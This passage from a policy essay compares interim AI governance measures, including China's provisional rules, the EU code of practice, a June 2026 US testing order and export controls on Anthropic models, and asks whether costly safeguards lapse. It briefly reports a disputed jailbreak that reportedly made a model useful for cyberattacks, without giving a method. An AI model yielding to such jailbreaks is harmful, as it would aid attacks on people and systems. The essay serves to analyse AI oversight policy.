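Rules labeled "interim" or "provisional" can last for decades in Chinese law. China's Provisional Regulations on Value-Added Tax took effect in 1994, and a permanent law replaced them only in January 2026, 32 years later. By the stricter test used for blockchains and internet protocols, China's interim AI measures hardly qualify as a stopgap, since the authorities have not committed to ending them. The measures also give the regulator broad discretion over which services may open, so it has little reason to replace them quickly.

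### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has a better-defined interim measure. The Act sets out duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models in broad terms, and European standards bodies are supposed to write the details. Until they publish a harmonized standard, meaning one that the EU recognizes as a way to comply, companies can follow a code of practice instead.

Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties in August 2026, a year after they began.

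The successor depends on people who write standards and have already missed deadlines. Their standards for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, were so late that in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the related duties. There was also no harmonized standard for general-purpose models at that time.

It is not yet clear whether the code will become permanent, and it may do little harm if it lasts for many years. Companies that have arranged their work around it will want the eventual standard to resemble it, so its provisions could survive in that standard. Whether the code improves in the meantime matters more, because AI abilities that were too weak to be a concern in 2025 may need new safeguards long before a standards committee finishes its work.

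### The June 2026 order and the export controls

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for the most capable AI models. The summary in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order does not authorize any mandatory licensing. The process, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes, is:

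1. National security agencies develop a secret test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps to set the threshold and decides which models meet it.
3. Companies that take part give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure.

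Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls. Its letter of 12 June required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably identify users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department probably used a procedure that lets it require a licence immediately, without public consultation.

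The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, gave the government's account. He said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that made Fable useful as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, known weaknesses that other public models could also find.

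The restrictions were stopgaps that ended within weeks. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that on 26 June the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 to a small group on 26 June, at the government's request, and described this as a step before a wider release. By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

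The government continued to influence releases after the individual restrictions ended. In July, CNBC's sources said officials were deciding which companies could use new models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). A White House official denied that the White House approved private companies' releases.

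Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not publish it. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later declined to release key documents to a non-profit despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

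In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner works for the Center for American Progress, which opposes much of the administration's agenda. But the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much closer to the administration's politics, had reached a similar conclusion in June. Its paper *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the government had first removed one company's model and then persuaded another company to limit its release.

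"Licensing in practice" fairly describes those two releases. OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request, but it had just seen what happened to a company that refused one. Two cases within two weeks are a small sample, and they differed because Anthropic's model was already public when someone found a jailbreak.

Neither the order nor its framework fits the five outcomes, because nobody in the administration called them temporary. If the administration broke an assurance, it was about how far the government's power would reach. Stopgaps can also grow beyond their promised scope, and the Internet Architecture Board's first test, whether people extend a short-term fix to other problems, applies here too. Within weeks, a program for testing cyberattack skills had become part of a wider practice of deciding who could use new models.

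### Whether costly safeguards lapse first

The earlier models predict that safeguards will lapse if they burden their operator, while arrangements that give the operator money or power will stay. The AI record contains cases on both sides:

| Measure | Effect on the operator | What happened | Fits the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Could halt its main business | Dropped in 2026 | Yes |
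| Security against sophisticated insiders | More security work | Excluded before ASL-3 began | Yes |
| ASL-3 classifiers | More computing, some wrongly blocked requests | Kept and made permanent | No |
| Biden's reporting requirements | Gave the government information and influence | Revoked in 2025 | No |
| June 2026 export controls | Let the government decide who could use two models | Lifted after 19 days, but the government can use them again | Partly |
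| Secret US testing framework | Gives the government discretion | Still in place | Yes |

Anthropic's classifiers are the most useful exception. They cost money and annoy some customers, yet the company kept them for later models without any law that specifically required them. Anthropic says it could apply ASL-3 alone "at reasonable costs", and a pause could have cost it far more. The prediction therefore needs to account for the size of the burden. A company may keep a safeguard indefinitely if the burden is small enough, especially if the safeguard also protects the company's reputation and reduces the chance of a disaster that people would blame on it.

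Anthropic's smaller revisions also made its policy easier to follow. In October 2024 it admitted that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It gave sensible reasons for both changes, including that rushed tests are often poor, but a company that writes its own rules tends to notice more problems with the rules that inconvenience it.

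Government powers ended when the people in charge changed. In another example from Rozenshtein, the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era rule that put model weights on the export control list. An operator may want to keep its discretion, but a new government may want to end a predecessor's program because it sees the program as an opponent's achievement. Executive orders are therefore less durable than their effect on companies might suggest, though this is little evidence of whether a government will give up a power while still in office.

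The comparison is limited because it covers only six measures, all of which attracted attention, and three of them come from Anthropic's policy. Anthropic also documents its changes unusually well, and a company that quietly weakened its precautions might not appear in such a table.

### How far the older cases apply to AI

The record from networks and software is a poor guide to AI, which changes much faster than the internet's naming system did. Anthropic published eight versions of its policy in 32 months. With each new model, the company can also reconsider which safeguards to apply, whereas .arpa could continue without any decision. If a company had a 90% chance of keeping a safeguard at each release, the safeguard would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten releases. Frequent decisions therefore make a measure less likely to persist through neglect, but give its operator more chances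 to drop it.

An AI safeguard can also remain in place but become inadequate as models grow more capable. A rollup's security council, by contrast, can do roughly the same job from one year to the next. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to resist criminals and other non-state attackers, and it recognized that more capable models would need protection against stronger attackers. RLHF relies on people to judge a model's work, and they become worse judges as the work gets harder. Assessing an AI safety measure therefore requires knowing both whether it survived and whether it still matches what the models can do.

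The most important difference is the goal. Blockchain developers generally want to remove human override, and under Buterin's model they should wait until the code is reliable enough. With AI, the replacement for human oversight would often be the AI's own judgment. Engineers can test and formally check a proof system, but Anthropic concedes that the science of evaluating AI models is not yet advanced enough for decisive answers. By Buterin's reasoning, people should keep the ability to overrule such a system, and provisional oversight that becomes permanent may be a success.

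That argument supports human control in general, but it does not show that the same small group should keep that control or work in secret. Under the June order, the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists suggests having independent research centres check the evaluations and publishing the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and let courts review restrictions. These changes would keep people in charge while making it easier to correct their mistakes.

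In other respects, the older cases apply fairly well. Operators respond to incentives whether they run a sequencer or an AI laboratory. The IOTA Foundation would remove the Coordinator when its own researchers were satisfied, and Anthropic likewise judged for itself whether its models had crossed a threshold. China's measures have no exit condition, and the public cannot tell whether the American framework has one.

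Organizations also come to depend on AI safety measures. Laws in California and New York now require companies to publish safety frameworks, which some companies first did voluntarily. These laws make it harder for a company to drop its framework, but it can still weaken the contents. Trusted partners in the American program may come to rely on early access to new models, which would give them a reason to defend the program. People outside government can't easily find out how many of these partners there are.

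The older evidence is therefore more useful for predicting who will try to keep or drop a measure than how long it will last. For example, the rate at which programmers remove temporary code is almost no help in predicting how long a months-old secret government program will last.

### Early choices and keeping options open

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that early decisions about design and governance create lasting path dependence, and uses the internet as an example. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the report after vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024, and Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes led the work. The internet's designers gave security a low priority, and later engineers had to add protection to systems already in wide use. The report concludes that AI developers and lawmakers should assess risks early, while they can still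 change the basic design.

The history of secure DNS supports this, since engineers could add signatures only by getting hundreds of domains and registrars to cooperate. But path dependence is also a reason to be careful about early rules, because a bad law may last as long as a bad design. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can most easily change a technology when they know too little about its effects, and that by the time they understand the effects, change has become slow and expensive. He recommended choices that are easy to correct.

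California followed some of this advice in the law it passed in September 2025. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, without prescribing particular safeguards. It also requires a state department to recommend updates to the main definitions every year from 2027. Unlike a sunset clause, this allows revision without the risk that the protection will lapse because legislators fail to agree.

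A safeguard can be worth more if its operator is free to drop it when it turns out not to work. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 a year and is equally likely to prevent harm of 30 a year or none, and its operator will find out which after one year. Keeping it permanently is worth 5 a year on average, because 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5. Keeping it after the first year only if it works is worth an average of 10 a year from then on, because the operator has an even chance of gaining 20 a year or nothing.

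The extra value disappears if the operator ignores the evidence. The value falls back to 5 a year if the operator always keeps the safeguard, and to zero if it always drops the safeguard because of the cost. The operator faces the same choice when the evidence never becomes clear, as happened with Anthropic's biology tests. With these numbers, keeping the safeguard is the better default. If the possible harm were 15 a year, keeping the safeguard would lose 2.5 a year on average. The argument for making an uncertain precaution permanent is therefore strongest when the precaution costs little and the harm could be catastrophic.
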